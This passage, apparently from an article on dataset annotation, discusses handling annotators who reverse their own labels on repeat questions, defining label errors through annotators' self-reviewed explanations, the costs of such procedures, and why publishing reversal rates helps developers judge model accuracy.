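A second option is to keep every answer, including both halves of each repeat, and give users the whole distribution. This suits contested questions, where the disagreement is itself a useful result. The repeats then show how much of a split comes from annotators changing their own answers. Five annotators are too few to measure this for one item, but 5,000 repeats divided among 20 topics would give each topic's reversal rate to within four or five percentage points. A developer could then train a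 model to reproduce lasting disagreement about abortion, for example, without also training it to be inconsistent.

Annotators' reasons give the best grounds for calling a particular label a mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a strict definition based on the second round that Weber-Genzel and colleagues ran. A label counts as an error only if the annotator who gave it later decides that their own explanation for it doesn't make sense. This keeps minority views in the dataset, because no annotator can overrule another's label. It misses arbitrary labels when the annotator finds their own explanation convincing both times.

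The full procedure is expensive. Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected 1,933 explained labels on 500 items, and all four annotators judged each one in a second round, for a total of 7,732 judgments. If annotators explained and later reviewed only their own labels, at 30 seconds per explanation and ten per review, this would add $6,667 to the budget above. A cheaper plan is to repeat a tenth of the labels and ask for an explanation only when the answer changes. At a 14% reversal rate, this would require 700 explanations and add another $70. The explanations would show which second answers to keep, which items to rewrite and which labels to mark as undecided.

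Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest offering an "unsure" option and not penalising people who use it. This reveals some of the wavering the first time a question is asked, at no extra cost. But it changes the question, so a dataset builder who needs to know which way undecided people lean should ask for that separately.

At a minimum, a dataset builder can publish the repeated labels and remove nothing. Users can then apply their own filters, and the hard cases remain available to people who study them. The reversal rate is useful even to people who never look at individual labels. If it is 14%, the best possible model will match only 86% to 92% of single labels, depending on which of the two cases applies to the annotators. Without the reversal rate, a developer whose model scores 90% can't tell whether it has room to improve or has started to learn the annotators' slips.
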